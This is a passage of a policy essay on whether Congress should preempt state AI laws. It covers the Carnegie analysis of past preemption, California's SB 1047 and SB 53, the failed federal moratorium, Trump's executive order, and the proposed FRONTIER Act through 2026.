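Lofgren could be wrong about how fast Congress will act and still be right that Washington is the better regulator. Opponents of state AI laws warn of a patchwork, in which a developer selling one model across the country has to comply with many states' laws. Bateman and colleagues also use the word "patchwork", but they worry mainly about gaps between the rules rather than the overlaps that concern developers.

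Carnegie's fullest treatment of this question is *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (2025), by Yiqin Fu and Alasdair Phillips-Robins. Bateman's program published it, but he is not an author. Fu and Phillips-Robins examine how Congress has handled earlier technologies. They find that Congress has usually preempted state law, or displaced it with federal law, to keep conflicting rules from splitting a national industry, to stop one state from setting policy for everyone, or to use federal expertise.

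Vehicle emissions rules are an example of the first motive. California set the country's first limits in the early 1960s, and carmakers treated the state as a special case. When New York, Pennsylvania and others began considering their own limits, the industry asked for a national standard. Congress overrode state rules in 1967 but let California seek a waiver, so carmakers had two standards to meet. The second motive explains what happened to Vermont's labeling rule for genetically modified food. Less than a month after the rule took effect in 2016, President Obama signed a law that replaced it with a much weaker federal one. About half the states had similar proposals pending at the time.

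Fu and Phillips-Robins think the case for federal regulation is strongest for the development of foundation models, which SB 1047 would have regulated, because developers sell much the same product everywhere and federal agencies are better placed to hire experts on weapons and other extreme risks. But the feared chaos had not occurred when they wrote in September 2025. States had passed 107 AI laws in 2024, most of them narrow, and only Colorado had placed extensive duties on developers. They also warn that a single federal regulator can become a bottleneck, as critics say of the Food and Drug Administration and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

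The problems a patchwork of state laws causes depend largely on how the laws differ. If one state requires an audit and another a published safety plan, a developer can do both and sell the same model in each state, at a real but limited expense. If one state demands a disclosure that another forbids, the developer can't comply with both, however much it spends. And if one state's rules are far stricter than the rest, developers may follow them everywhere, which subjects people in other states to a policy their own elected officials didn't choose. SB 1047 mainly raised this last concern.

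### From the veto to December 2026

In June 2025, a working group that Newsom set up after the veto published the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li; Jennifer Chayes, a computer scientist at Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, Carnegie's president and one of Bateman's co-signatories on the Bellagio paper. The group favored transparency, outside evaluation, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, but did not back any particular bill.

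Newsom signed SB 53, a successor to SB 1047, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. It requires large frontier developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. It does not include the kind of duty of reasonable care that Surman, Weil and the Carnegie authors had disagreed about, and it does not require a yearly audit. New York passed a comparable law. In 2026 the Illinois legislature approved a bill that would bring back SB 1047's idea of independent audits, requiring an outside auditor to check whether developers follow their own policies, as ABC News reported in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

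Meanwhile, Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from regulating AI. In May 2025, the House was considering a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. More than 30 California legislators from both parties objected in a letter, according to the California State Assembly's *Bipartisan Coalition Defends California's Role in Responsible AI Innovation* (2025). On 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The proposal would have displaced most state AI laws without replacing them with a federal rule, which Fu and Phillips-Robins say Congress does not typically do.

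President Trump then turned to executive power. His December 2025 order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws it considered onerous. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules could override a law like Colorado's. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, says neither the president nor the commission has that authority, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Colorado had replaced its law with a milder one in May, before any court ruled on suits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. The signatories' complaint about ill-fitting powers applies to the Trump administration as well as to Biden's.

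Bills in Congress have moved closer to replacing state rules with federal ones. In June 2026, Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released a draft that would have preempted state laws for three years, as Roll Call reported in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the draft could override the state laws on frontier developers.

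Their later bill, the FRONTIER Act, is narrower. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes requirements that increase with the size of the developer, including independent audits and incident reports. According to Broadband Breakfast, the bill would bar states from adding new duties for developers on risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting, but would preserve generally applicable law. If SB 1047 had been law, the FRONTIER Act would probably have overridden its audit requirement and 72-hour reporting rule. The ordinary tort duty that Kohler and Klaus describe would have remained, and perhaps also SB 1047's own duty of reasonable care, since it falls outside those three subjects.

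In November, Trahan called for "floor preemption", which would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, so her version has a better chance there than it had in 2026. Floor preemption would leave developers with some of the variation that preemption is supposed to end, and someone would have to decide which state laws count as more protective. That is easy when only one of two laws requires a yearly audit, but much harder when one imposes a strict duty to publish safety plans and the other gives people a broad right to sue.
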